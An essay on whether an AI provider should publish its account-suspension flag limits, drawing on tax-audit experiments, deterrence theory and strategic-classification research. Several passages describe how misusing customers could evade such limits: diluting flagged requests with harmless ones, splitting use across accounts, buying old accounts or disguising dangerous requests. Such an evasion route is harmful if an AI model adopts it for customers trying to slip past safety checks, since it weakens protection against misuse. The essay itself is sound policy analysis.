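Real taxpayers rarely reveal how much they hide, so economists also study evasion in experiments where they know everyone's true income. For a 2006 working paper, *Audit Information Dissemination, Taxpayer Communication, and Compliance Behavior*, Alm, Jackson and McKee recruited 326 students at the University of Tennessee. In each of 30 rounds, the students earned money by sorting numbers quickly, decided how much of it to declare, and paid 35% tax on the declared amount. A computer then audited some of them at random. Students caught underreporting owed the missing tax plus a 150%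 fine.

The researchers varied the chance of an audit between 5% and 40% and told only some groups what it was. They also told some groups how many audits had taken place in the previous round, and let others send each other messages about their experiences. On average, the students declared less of their income when they knew the audit rate:

| Other information the students received | Audit rate announced | Audit rate not announced |
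|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 59.4% |
| Results of the previous round's audits | 44.5% | 64.6% |
| Messages from other students | 51.6% | 64.9% |

At most of these rates, a student who cared only about the average payout would have done best to declare nothing. Students who had to guess may have feared more audits than the computer carried out, as Italian firms apparently did.

But Alm and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion from a statistical analysis that controlled for differences such as age, sex and accumulated earnings. They reported that announcing the audit rate raised compliance by 6.7 percentage points, and that official information as a whole raised it by 1.4 points. However, the estimated effect of announcing the rate grows with the rate, and would reach 6.7 points only if the computer audited everyone. At 40%, the highest rate in the experiment, it is less than three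 points.

In the published version, *Getting the word out* (2009), Alm, Jackson and McKee advised tax authorities to announce their audit rates in advance, provided people would believe them. They also found that the effect of reporting past audits depended on whether people already knew the current rate. Given the averages in the working paper, this experiment weakly supports announcing a low audit rate.

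Alm and McKee, in *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance*, used a similar tax game with 144 students to test what happens when people learn in advance whether they will be audited. In some groups, the computer chose whom to audit after the students had filed their returns. In others, it chose beforehand, and each student saw the result before deciding what to declare. Students who knew they would be audited declared nearly everything. Those who knew they would not be declared much less, and because they were the majority, overall compliance fell. The same could happen if a provider showed customers a running count of their flags next to the limit. A customer with 490 flags out of 500 would become careful, while one with 20 would learn that it could collect many more before being suspended.

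### Which case would a published flag limit resemble?

Firms in Italy and Spain reported figures that put them on the safer side of the audit threshold. Italian firms below the threshold declared more to reach it, while Spanish firms declared less to get under it, so in Spain every response to the threshold cost the tax authority money.

Suppose an AI provider announced that it would suspend any account with flags on more than 1% of its requests. Customers would be safe below the threshold, as taxpayers were in Spain, but Spain wanted more declared revenue and a provider wants fewer violations, so the incentives are closer to Italy's. A customer at 1.5% would have a reason to screen its users more strictly. A tutoring firm at 0.2% would learn that it could loosen its filter, which might help pupils with lawful chemistry questions but could also let more abuse through. Total violations could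 rise or fall depending on how many customers were above or below the threshold, and providers don't publish those figures.

The comparison with Italy is also less favourable because Italy predicted a separate figure for each firm, while a limit of 1% would apply to everyone, like the Spanish line. A computer security company might exceed the limit through lawful work alone, while a recipe app might never come near it. A provider could instead set limits by type of business, based on the flag rates of similar customers. It would then have to verify each customer's type of business, because someone planning misuse could get a higher limit by posing as a security company.

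A fixed threshold can also become outdated. Spain never adjusted its threshold for inflation or economic growth, and the number of firms above it more than tripled between 1995 and 2007 while the unit's staffing stagnated. A flag limit could become outdated much faster, since a provider can change its classifier at any time.

The most important question is how easily customers could manipulate the flag rate. An Italian firm that tried to offset its extra revenue with invented costs raised its own threshold. A limit on the share of flagged requests has no such safeguard. A customer misusing the service, with 100 flags in 2,000 requests, could cut its flag rate from 5% to 1% by adding 8,000 harmless requests at the normal price. It could also spread its requests over several accounts, much as some Spanish owners reportedly divided their companies. A limit on the number of flags would stop customers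 from diluting their flags with harmless requests, but not from using several accounts, and it would penalise large customers.

Gerico also showed Italian firms where they stood relative to the threshold before they filed, when they could still revise their figures. An API customer that knew the limit but could not see its own flags would not know how close it was to that limit. It also could not revise its figures at the end of the month, so it would have to change how it screened requests before sending them.

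Finally, a tax authority benefits from partial compliance. If a firm that is evading tax declares €100,000 instead of €90,000, the state collects more tax even though the firm is still cheating. An AI provider also benefits if a customer commits 99 minor violations, such as insults, instead of 300, but a single successful request for instructions to make a nerve agent could be a disaster. The Italian results are therefore some reason to consider publishing a limit for minor violations, but they don't support publishing one for the most dangerous violations.

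## When does it pay an enforcer to announce where it checks?

Economic models suggest that when an enforcer cannot check everyone, announcing where it will check works better if checks spread evenly would be too thin to deter anyone, and secrecy works better if even a small risk of being checked is enough. An AI provider faces both situations, because a business may depend on its account and so be deterred by a small risk of losing it, while a misuser can often open another. However, most of these models deal with where an enforcer checks, while a suspension threshold sets how many violations it tolerates.

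### What it takes to deter someone

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the American economist Gary Becker treated crime as a decision like any other. In the simplest version of his theory, a person breaks a rule when

b > p × f

Here b is what the person gains from the offence, p is the chance of being caught, and f is the penalty.

Suppose the tutoring firm could save $500 a month by dropping its filter, but a suspension would cost it $200,000. If dropping the filter creates a 1% chance of suspension each month, the expected loss is $2,000 a month, so the firm keeps the filter. At the same risk, a misuser whose account costs $20 to replace loses an average of 20 cents, and only $20 if suspension is certain. If the forbidden answers are worth more than $20 to this person, checking won't deter them, however much of it there is, although a suspension may still interrupt them.

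Harbaugh, Mocan and Visser, in *Theft and Deterrence*, tested Becker's reasoning by letting students take real money from each other. A higher chance of getting caught deterred theft more when the penalty was bigger, as the formula implies. Suspension hurts an established business more than the owner of a throwaway account, so better detection should deter the business much more.

Becker's approach can lead to absurd conclusions if the enforcer can choose any penalty. Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 magazine article, points out that the early models implied an efficient tax system would torture and hang cheats, because it would then need very few audits. AI providers, by contrast, can do little beyond closing accounts, suing, or reporting serious cases to the authorities. To deter misusers, they have to catch more of them or make accounts harder to replace, for example by verifying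 customers' identities.

### Ten patrols on 100 miles of road

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asked whether teachers should tell pupils what an exam will cover, and used police patrols as a metaphor. Suppose ten patrols cover 100 miles of road, each catches everyone who speeds on its mile, and the fine is 100. If the patrols hide, a driver who speeds on any given mile has a 10% chance of being caught, so the average fine is 10.

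If patrols cover ten miles of a 100-mile road and the fine is 100, hiding them makes the expected fine for speeding 10 a mile. When speeding is worth 5 a mile to every driver, that deters it on the whole road. Announcing the patrols' positions would then be a mistake, because drivers would slow down for those ten miles and speed on the other 90. But when speeding is worth 20 a mile, hidden patrols deter nobody, while announced patrols still prevent speeding on the ten miles they cover, because a certain fine of 100 outweighs a gain of 20.

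Lazear concluded that teachers should announce exactly what the test requires when pupils find learning hard, because those pupils may otherwise decide that studying the whole subject isn't worth the effort. Pupils who learn easily will study all of it if any part might come up.

The police can also announce the patrols' positions less exactly. If speeding is worth 20 to a driver, the police could say that all ten patrols are somewhere on a particular 50-mile stretch. The chance of a fine there is 20%, which is just enough to deter drivers, assuming that those who would break even obey the limit. The announcement then deters speeding on 50 miles instead of ten.

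Real roads have both kinds of driver. Suppose speeding is worth 5 a mile to half of them and 20 to the other half:

| What the police do | Driving on which they deter speeding |
|---|---|
| Hide ten patrols across all 100 miles | 50% |
| Announce the exact ten miles | 10% |
| Announce a 50-mile stretch and leave the rest unpatrolled | 50% |
| Announce heavy patrols on a third of the road and light ones elsewhere | 67% |

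In the last row, the police put two-thirds of their patrols on a third of the road, which creates a 20% risk there and deters every driver there. The remaining patrols create a 5% risk elsewhere, which deters only the drivers who gain little from speeding. Spreading the patrols evenly is wasteful because it exposes those drivers to twice the risk needed to deter them, while the others keep speeding.

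The result depends on how much people gain from an offence compared with what they stand to lose. Cautious businesses are like the drivers who value speeding at 5, so a small risk of suspension from unannounced checks is enough to deter them. Deterring determined misusers takes a much higher risk, which a provider might create by announcing closer checks on dangerous subjects. OpenAI already does something similar when it tells customers about its extra checks on biology and cybersecurity. However, misusers with throwaway accounts may have so little to lose that no risk of suspension deters them, like drivers who value speeding at more than 100 and would speed even with a patrol on every mile.

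Another assumption in the models is that checks are scarce. A provider's classifiers can score every request, so its equivalent of a patrol is a human review or an expensive automated one. If a provider can afford to review every suspicious account, it doesn't need to concentrate its reviews on some of them.

### Announced crackdowns on Belgian motorways

The policy in the last row of the table follows from a more general result in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010). The paper begins with a town of 100 people, in which 50 always obey the law and the other 50 will offend unless they are sure of being caught. The police can check 50 people but can't tell the two groups apart. If they check people at random, all 50 potential criminals offend. Now suppose half the people have brown eyes and half have blue, and eye colour has nothing to do with crime. If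 the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else, only the 25 potential criminals with blue eyes offend.

Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need more than two levels of checking, however people's gains from crime vary. Announced crackdowns help if the first small increases in risk deter few people and larger ones deter many. If each increase deters fewer people than the one before, the police should check everyone equally.

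The researchers tested the theory on speed checks in the Belgian province of East Flanders between 2000 and 2003. The police announced that they would monitor a section of motorway for a particular six-hour period, but hid the camera and did not say which direction it would face. A driver's chance of passing a working camera was roughly 20% to 24% on an announced section and 1% to 2% otherwise. The police planned the announcements at least a month ahead and rotated them between roads, so the timing was not simply a response to bad weather or heavy traffic.

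Announcements reduced the share of drivers who were speeding by 5% to 16% on one of the two main motorways and by 8% to 19% on the other, depending on the statistical model. This was a modest response to a risk that had increased at least 14-fold. On the second motorway, about 5% of drivers sped without an announcement and at least 4% still did with one.

The police also acted much as they should under the theory. When their budget rose from about 34,000 tickets in 2000 to 78,000 in 2002, they made far more announcements but kept the level of checking during each one about the same. Even so, the data do not show that announcing worked better than keeping every check secret. The theory depends on how drivers would respond to levels of checking between the two that the police used, and the researchers could not observe those responses.

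The Belgian police left some information out of their announcements, including how fast a driver could go before getting a ticket. The motorway limit was 120 km/h, but during these years the police did not systematically ticket anyone below 136. That tolerance is the closest equivalent to a suspension threshold. If the police had published it, some drivers would presumably have treated 135 as the new limit. The Belgian policy is therefore a precedent for telling customers which subjects a provider is watching closely, but not for telling them how many flags it tolerates.

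Crackdowns work only if people can't easily move out of the group that the police are checking. In the theoretical example, citizens cannot change their eye colour. In Belgium, drivers could avoid an announced section only by taking country roads with lower limits and traffic lights, while obeying the limit for the whole section added only about three minutes to their trip.

A misuser can easily escape a crackdown on new accounts by buying an old one, but a crackdown on a subject is harder to escape. A person who wants instructions for making a nerve agent gains nothing from hearing that the provider checks less closely for insults, although they could disguise the request or use another company's model.

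### Announcing part of the truth

An announcement can also be deliberately imprecise. In *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking*, Hernández and Neeman (2022) consider a driver who will park illegally unless the chance of a fine is at least one in three. An inspector is nearby a quarter of the time. If the city says nothing, the driver always parks illegally. If the city always reveals whether an inspector is nearby, it deters the driver a quarter of the time.

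The city can do better with two messages. When an inspector is nearby, it announces that the risk is high. When no inspector is nearby, it gives the same message two-thirds of the time and otherwise announces that enforcement is "as usual". It therefore announces a high risk with probability

1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 3/4

An inspector is nearby on a third of these occasions, because 1/4 is a third of 3/4. That is just enough to deter the driver, so the city now prevents illegal parking three-quarters of the time with the same number of inspectors. The drawback is that the driver knows "as usual" means there is no risk.

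The driver's estimate of the risk is right on average, because the city tells everyone how it chooses its messages. The city also has to stick to that method. If it announced a high risk every day, the driver would ignore the message, go back to assuming a one-in-four risk, and no longer be deterred. Hernández and Neeman think a city can commit to its method because journalists would notice if it cheated, and it would lose credibility.

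An AI provider could similarly warn customers that it will review usage more closely in some weeks. But nobody outside the company can count its reviewers, so customers would have to take the warnings on trust. A business that has used the service for years may have reason to believe them, but a misuser with a new account has no experience to judge them by.

Like Eeckhout and colleagues' argument, Hernández and Neeman's depends on there being a critical level of risk below which enforcement has little effect. They cite two American policing experiments as partial support. Doubling patrols across large areas of Kansas City had no statistically significant effect on street crime, but doubling them at small crime hot spots in Minneapolis reduced total crime by 6% to 13%. They add that the method suits offences that people won't commit elsewhere instead.

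*Deterrence of Unwanted Behavior* (Hernández, Neeman and Zultan, 2023), a later laboratory experiment, shows when concentration backfires. Participants chose between a safe payment and a gamble that stood for breaking a rule. Some saw a colour on the screen that indicated whether the risk of a penalty was currently higher or lower than average, and they learned from experience what the colour meant.

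| Payoff from breaking the rule (unpunished / punished) | Choices to break it at a uniform risk | Effect of visibly concentrating the risk |
|---|---|---|
| +50 / −10 | 59% | Fewer violations |
| +30 / −30 | 33% | No effect |
| +10 / −50 | 12% | More violations |

When violations were rare, a uniform risk of being caught was already deterring most people, and revealing when the risk was low gave them an opportunity to break the rule. Most API customers are probably closer to the last row, with little to gain from a violation and a lot to lose. This supports keeping ordinary customers somewhat uncertain about checks, and announcing closer checks only where violations are common or tempting.

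Providers could also choose which facts about penalties to reveal. Agranov and Buyalskaya (2021), in *Deterrence Effects of Enforcement Schemes*, gave participants different information about the range of possible fines for lying and found that revealing only the minimum fine was especially effective. A provider could announce the minimum penalty for a confirmed violation, such as a formal warning or a block on the end user, without saying how many flags lead to suspension.

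### Promising to check everyone below a line

In *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* (1985), Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde studied a rule under which the tax authority audits everyone who reports income below a cutoff and nobody who reports more. They found that this rule does at least as well as random audits. If taxes and fines are fixed sums, it is also the cheapest way to make people report truthfully.

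Suppose the cutoff is €60,000, one shop earns €40,000, and another earns €90,000. The first shop reports its true income, because reports below the cutoff are audited. The second reports €60,000 and avoids an audit. The only shop audited is the honest one, and the audit brings in no extra tax. But if the authority skipped that audit to save money, the richer shop could report €40,000 the following year. The authority has to carry out audits that it knows will find nothing, which is why economists say the rule requires commitment.

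In *Hierarchical Design and Enforcement of Income Tax Policies* (1993), Isabel Sánchez and Joel Sobel considered a tax agency with a limited budget. The agency's best policy was to audit reports of income below a cutoff just often enough to make lying unprofitable, and to audit none above it. If a cheat who is caught pays g times the evaded tax, the agency has to audit at least 1/g of the reports below the cutoff. If the payment is double the evaded tax, it has to audit half of them.

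These results are the best theoretical support for a published threshold, and the Italian scheme relied on similar incentives. But if an AI provider published its limit on flags and misusers stayed under it, the accounts above it would belong disproportionately to honest businesses with many false positives. A business may not survive a suspension, so the harm could be much greater than that of auditing an honest shop. The theory therefore supports publishing a threshold for review much more than one for automatic suspension.

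Kim Border and Joel Sobel went further and worked out the best tax system for an authority that could also set the penalties. According to Caltech, this system would give a rebate to anyone whose audit showed they had told the truth, so honest people would want to be audited. Border doubted that lawmakers would agree. A provider could do this more easily by giving credit to customers it had wrongly suspended, which would also give it a reason to avoid mistakes.

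*The Tax Compliance Game*, by Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, models a tax authority that can't commit itself to an audit policy and audits only when an audit is worth the cost. The paper divides taxpayers into habitual compliers, who always tell the truth, and strategic players, who lie when they expect to gain from it. In the example that follows, the figures are illustrative and everyone cares only about average payoffs.

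Of 100 taxpayers, 60 have low incomes and 40 have high incomes. Twenty of the high earners will lie if they expect to save money by it. Each can save 10 in tax by claiming a low income, but pays 20 in total if caught. An audit costs the authority 4. If it audited more than half of the low-income reports, nobody would lie and the audits would waste money. If it audited fewer than half, all 20 would lie. It therefore audits half, so that lying neither gains nor loses money on average. The number of liars settles where the average audit recovers its cost, which happens when a fifth of low-income reports are false, because 20% × 20 = 4. With 60 honest low-income reports, that means 15 liars.

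If the number of strategic players rises from 20 to 30, there are still 15 liars, because any more would make extra audits profitable and the authority would audit more. Announcing a stricter policy wouldn't reduce that number, since taxpayers would know that the authority had no reason to carry it out.

Committing to a cutoff may be worth less in practice than in theory. In *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing*, Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2012) studied the Italian agency that checks whether firms have paid their labour taxes. They estimated that it would collect only about 5% more if it could enforce a strict cutoff. They also explain that staff might undermine a cutoff, because inspectors rewarded for finding evasion will want to audit firms above it, where the cheats are, and inspectors who earn no reward may not audit anyone.

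A provider that publishes a threshold would be making two promises that could be hard to keep. If the limit were 500 flags, it would have to suspend a valuable customer with 600 and leave alone a suspicious one with 490. Automating suspensions can make the first promise more believable, but only by removing the judgment that protects customers from false positives. If customers expect the provider to make exceptions whenever it suits its business, the published number will do little to deter or reassure them.

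Secrecy and lack of commitment are separate problems, though. A provider can bind its staff to a secret limit or publish a limit it often ignores. Caltech treats the IRS's secret audit formula as a sign that the agency has not committed, but an agency could follow a secret formula faithfully for years.

### Does uncertainty deter people?

Under Becker's condition, uncertainty about the risk of being caught makes no difference by itself. A person who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0% or 10% should behave as if it were 5%. Secrecy deters people only if they overestimate the risk, dislike uncertainty, or can reduce their risk by being more careful.

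*Randomness in Tax Enforcement* (Suzanne Scotchmer and Joel Slemrod, 1989) models taxpayers who dislike risk and don't know how much income an auditor will decide they should have reported, because tax law is ambiguous and auditors differ. Under plausible assumptions about people's attitudes to risk, this uncertainty makes them report more, as insurance against a harsh auditor. An API customer who doesn't know how a reviewer will interpret its flags is in a similar position. A business whose only product depends on its account has good reason to insure itself by screening more strictly, but a misuser with 50 accounts doesn't, because good luck with some accounts will offset the loss of others.

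In *Ambiguity about Audit Probability, Tax Compliance, and Taxpayer Welfare* (2005), Arthur Snow and Ronald Warren considered taxpayers who don't know the chance of an audit. Making the odds less clear increases compliance among taxpayers who dislike unknown odds and reduces it among those who are attracted to them, so the overall effect depends on how many there are of each. Secrecy probably works on cautious businesses, but the people most willing to misuse a model may also be the least troubled by unknown odds.

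Experimental evidence gives secrecy some support. In *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, Baker, Harel and Kugler found that people were more reluctant to break a rule when either the size of the penalty or the chance of detection was uncertain, even though the average penalty stayed the same. But uncertainty can also discourage lawful use, which a provider wants to avoid.

Richard Craswell and John Calfee explained in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that an unclear standard affects people in two ways. They might get away with a violation, which tempts them to be less careful. But extra care lowers their chance of being punished, which encourages them to do more than the law requires. Which effect is stronger depends on how unclear the standard is and how much they stand to lose.

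Suppose the tutoring firm would collect 500 flags a month without a filter. Each flag the filter prevents costs the firm $100, because the filter also turns away paying pupils with lawful questions. The provider counts flags at the end of the month and suspends the firm if the total is over the limit. A suspension would cost the firm $36,000. The average limit is 300 in each case below, but how much the firm knows about the limit varies.

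| What the firm knows about the limit | Flags it chooses to allow | Its chance of suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 300 | 300 | None |
| Between 200 and 400, all equally likely | 200 | None |
| Between 0 and 600, all equally likely | 500, with no filter | 83% |

In the second row, each flag above 200 raises the chance of suspension by half a percentage point, an average cost to the firm of $180. Preventing the flag costs only $100, so the firm screens more strictly than it would if it knew the limit. In the third row, each additional flag raises the chance by only a sixth of a percentage point, an average cost of $60, so the filter is no longer worth running. A provider that discloses too little about its limit can therefore convince some businesses that careful screening is not worth the money.

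A firm that would lose $600,000, however, tries to prevent every flag it can, because even in the third row each flag costs it $1,000 on average. Extreme secrecy leads the most dependent customers to screen too strictly and gives others little reason to screen at all.

Publishing the exact limit makes no difference to misusers who can replace their accounts cheaply. Suppose someone wants 500 forbidden answers a month and values each at $10. If their account costs $20 to replace, they will ignore the limit whether or not they know it.

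But if the provider verifies identities, and losing the account would cost this person $5,000, they stop at 200 forbidden requests when they know only that the limit is between 200 and 400. If the provider announces that the limit is 300, they send 100 more. Secrecy is therefore most useful against misusers who have a lot to lose, and a provider that makes accounts hard to replace gives up more by publishing its threshold.

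## When does a published scoring rule get gamed?

An API customer that knows how a provider scores accounts may be able to change its score without changing its conduct. Models of deterrence leave out this response because they cover only changes in how often people break a rule. Research on scoring rules suggests that publishing one does the most damage when people can easily change what it measures. Secrecy can also cause harm, because people who don't know a rule act on wrong guesses about it.

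### Improvement or gaming?

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to help decide whom to admit. Parents who heard about this could then fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) use this example in *Strategic Classification* to explain gaming, and connect it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

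Trying to score well on a measure can also do some good. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, point out that an exam may lead students to study and learn something.

An API customer could respond to a published threshold by improving its conduct or by gaming the limit. Suppose the tutoring firm learns that its provider suspends accounts at 500 flags a month. It could block the pupils who keep asking how to build bombs, or it could stay under the limit by dividing the same requests between two accounts. It could also block every question containing the word "explosive", which would stop some abuse but also many legitimate chemistry questions.

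### How a designer can allow for gaming

Hardt and colleagues describe a game with two players. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and can change their own features before Jury applies it. Contestant gains 1 if accepted and loses 1 if rejected, so acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection. A rejected Contestant will therefore change their features from x to an acceptable y only if

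c(x, y) < 2

where c is the cost of the change. Jury wants to give each person the verdict that their original features deserve. Because Jury knows the costs, it can predict how people will respond and choose a rule that is accurate after they have done so. Researchers call this strategic classification.

Suppose a provider gives each of its 1,000 accounts a conduct score, spread evenly from 0 to 100. It wants to keep accounts whose real conduct earns at least 50 and suspend the rest. Keeping an account is worth $2,000 to its owner. The owner can raise the score artificially, for instance by adding harmless requests, at a cost of $100 a point, so owners will pay for an increase of up to 20 points.

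If the provider publishes a cutoff of 50, every account that starts above 30 can reach it, and the provider keeps 200 accounts that it should have suspended. If it publishes a cutoff of 70, reaching the cutoff is worthwhile only for accounts that start above 50, so the provider keeps exactly the accounts it wanted.

Deserving customers pay for this accuracy. They didn't have to do anything when the cutoff was 50, but with a cutoff of 70, the 200 who start between 50 and 70 have to inflate their scores too, at an average cost of $1,000 each. A customer that starts at 51 spends $1,900 to keep an account worth $2,000.

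The harm is worse if some customers find gaming harder than others. Suppose half of them have no engineers and pay $200 a point, so they will buy only 10 points. At a cutoff of 70, the 50 of them who start between 50 and 60 lose accounts they deserved to keep. Lowering the cutoff to 60 keeps them but also keeps 50 customers in the other half who should be suspended. Any cutoff from 60 to 70 produces 50 mistakes, so the provider can only choose between wrongly suspending some customers and wrongly keeping others. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes work by Smitha Milli and colleagues on the "social burden" that a stricter cutoff puts on qualified people, and by Lily Hu and colleagues on groups that differ in how easily they can game a rule.

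Moving a cutoff to counter gaming is easy when there is only one score, but most classifiers use many features, which makes the best response much harder to work out. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that work under some assumptions about how hard it is for people to change their features. They also proved that the general problem is NP-hard even to solve approximately, so nobody expects to find a fast method that always works. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a classifier that no small adjustment would improve has no fast method unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

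A rough allowance for gaming can still help. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assumed that spammers would find some features hard to change. For example, a spammer whose message links to malware can't remove the link without defeating the message's purpose. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and the estimates of this difficulty were just roughly right.

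### What happens when people have to guess

In the example, a provider that kept its cutoff of 50 completely secret could make no mistakes and spare honest customers the expense of gaming. But Hardt and colleagues warn that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because information leaks, and outsiders can learn about a rule from its results. In Germany, a project asked the public to donate data so that it could reverse-engineer SCHUFA, a secret credit-scoring algorithm.

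Ghalme and colleagues studied what happens when people know part of a secret rule. In their model, people estimate the rule from examples, such as which of their friends got a loan. The designer has already allowed for gaming, but assumes that people's estimates are close enough to the real rule to make no difference. The researchers define

price of opacity = error rate when people respond to their estimate − error rate when they respond to the real rule

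If the price is positive, the designer would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

A small misunderstanding can lead to a high price. Return to the 1,000 accounts, with gaming at $100 a point for everyone, and suppose customers' guesses about a secret cutoff are wrong by two points:

| Real cutoff | What customers believe | Accounts wrongly kept | Accounts wrongly suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
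| 50 | 50 (published) | 200 | 0 |
| 50 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 52 | 180 | 0 |
| 70 | 70 (published) | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 68 | 0 | 200 |
| 70 | 72 | 0 | 20 |

When the real cutoff is 70 and customers believe it is 68, those who start between 48 and 68 raise their scores to 68 and stop there, two points short. Those who start between 68 and 70 think they are safe and do nothing. Only 20 accounts start between the two cutoffs, but the provider wrongly suspends 200. Ghalme and colleagues call this enlargement. People who game a rule gather just past where they think the cutoff is, so a slight error about the cutoff can affect all of them.

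In this example, secrecy helps the provider that hasn't allowed for gaming and hurts the one that has. Ghalme and colleagues likewise found cases in which secrecy reduced errors, although their experiments with synthetic data and loan requests showed that it can also increase them substantially. Secrecy could also disproportionately harm people with few social connections, presumably because they had fewer examples to learn from. A small developer with no contacts at other companies may have the same problem with a provider's hidden threshold.

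A provider that hides its cutoff also knows less about what customers are responding to, because it has to guess what they believe the cutoff is. Those beliefs can vary widely, as the competing theories about OpenAI's bans in November 2026 showed. Ghalme and colleagues found that the designer of a rule could allow for people's estimates if it could anticipate them, but they considered this less realistic.

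### Hiding the weights

The argument for secrecy is better when an enforcer wants people to do several things at once. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this argument to Jeremy Bentham, who thought civil service candidates would study a whole subject if they couldn't know which part the exam would cover. In a modern example, *U.S. News* published the weight it gave each factor in its ranking of American law schools. Some schools cut their full-time student numbers to raise their median test scores, or created make-work jobs for their graduates to improve their employment figures.

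In Ederer and colleagues' model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. The same problem could arise with API customers. Suppose a provider wants customers to screen for both fraud and weapons, and rewards them with points. One customer has ten hours a week for this. In an hour it can do 1.2 units of fraud screening or 1 unit of weapons screening. Other customers are better at weapons, and the provider can't tell who is who. (These figures are again illustrative.)

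If both tasks openly count for half, the customer earns 6 points by spending all its time on fraud and 5.5 by dividing its time equally, so it ignores weapons. Now suppose the provider will toss a coin to decide which task counts for 80% and which for 20%:

| How the customer spends its time | Points if fraud counts for 80% | Points if weapons count for 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on fraud | 9.6 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
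| Half on each | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.5 |

A customer that cares only about its average score still does not screen for weapons. A cautious customer may accept the lower average to avoid the risk of getting only 2.4 points, and would then do some screening for both kinds of misuse.

Ederer and colleagues show that for every opaque scheme of this kind, some transparent one produces the same total effort with less risk to the worker. Opacity is worthwhile only if the better balance between tasks makes up for the extra risk. It is never worthwhile if the worker has no private knowledge about which task is easier, if the worker isn't cautious enough to do both, or if the employer has little need for balance.

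Ederer and colleagues also identify three situations in which opacity does better than every transparent scheme that pays in proportion to measured results. In the first, the worker finds one task only slightly easier than the other. In the second, the worker is very risk-averse and the employer can measure performance accurately. In the third, random errors in measuring the two tasks are small or closely correlated, and opacity does better because the employer loses little by basing pay mostly on one task.

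A provider does want customers to balance their effort across tasks, since excellent fraud screening doesn't make up for letting weapons requests through. An established business that depends on its account is also likely to be cautious. So the model lends some support to Microsoft's practice of naming the factors that count without disclosing their weights. It doesn't support hiding the factors themselves, because customers can't balance tasks they don't know about. The model also assumes that the employer has to pay workers more to accept the risk, whereas an API provider that hides its weights may not compensate its customers for it.

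### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested disclosed and undisclosed rules on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, like the apps some lenders use to decide who gets a loan. Outside the study, one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out such a lender's secret rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

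The researchers first recorded how people used their phones without any incentive to change. To find out which behaviours were easy to manipulate, they then paid participants to change one behaviour at a time, for example by offering 12 Kenyan shillings for each incoming call. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours.

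The researchers used this information to design two kinds of rule for guessing a person's income, intelligence and other characteristics. They assumed people would keep using their phones as before when designing the standard rule, but allowed for gaming when designing the robust one. To predict income, for instance, the standard rule used outgoing calls, outgoing texts and incoming texts. The robust rule left out incoming texts and gave outgoing texts about a quarter of the weight they had in the standard rule.

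In the final stage, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, in a week if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner. Some saw only this offer, while others also saw the payment formula and a calculator showing what they would earn by changing their behaviour. The 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, gives one such formula: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

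The researchers compared what the app paid people with what it would have paid if it had known their true characteristics. The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) across all the characteristics:

| Rule | Undisclosed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. A robust rule, when disclosed, had an error only 9.3% higher than the undisclosed standard rule. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules could be due to chance.

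People who didn't see the formula often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. Only about 39% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75% among people who saw the formula.

The experiment probably makes secrecy look more effective than it would be in practice. Each challenge lasted only a week, and no participant faced a hidden formula after seeing one for the same characteristic. People dealing with a lender or an AI provider have longer to learn and can share what they find. On the other hand, people who misuse an AI model may be after something worth far more than $10 and try much harder. An average error in small payments is also a poor measure of the damage from one dangerous answer.

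Companies that keep their scoring rules secret often retrain them as people learn to game them. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, retraining never worked. The rule alternated between relying heavily on an easily manipulated behaviour and nearly ignoring it, and made poor decisions each time people adapted. The researchers chose the conditions to show how badly retraining can go, and it can work better under other conditions.

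A provider may be able to estimate how much disclosing a rule would increase its error before publishing anything. From the earlier stages of the experiment, the researchers predicted that switching to disclosed robust rules would increase the error by 9.8%, and they later observed an increase of 9.3%. But their model greatly overestimated the error of the disclosed standard rules. An AI provider could pay testers to try to change individual signals, much as the researchers paid people to change individual habits.

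### When does the fear of gaming justify secrecy?

Legal scholars dispute that disclosure simply ruins a rule. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) examines gaming in credit scoring, employment, criminal investigation and corporate reputation management. Algorithms rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins for qualities that are hard to observe. People change the proxies to get better treatment or, sometimes, to protest, and designers then correct the algorithm. Bambauer and Zarsky stress that these moves and countermoves affect fairness as well as efficiency. A countermove can therefore make a rule more accurate and still be a bad idea, as with the cutoff of 70, which cost honest customers $1,000 each.

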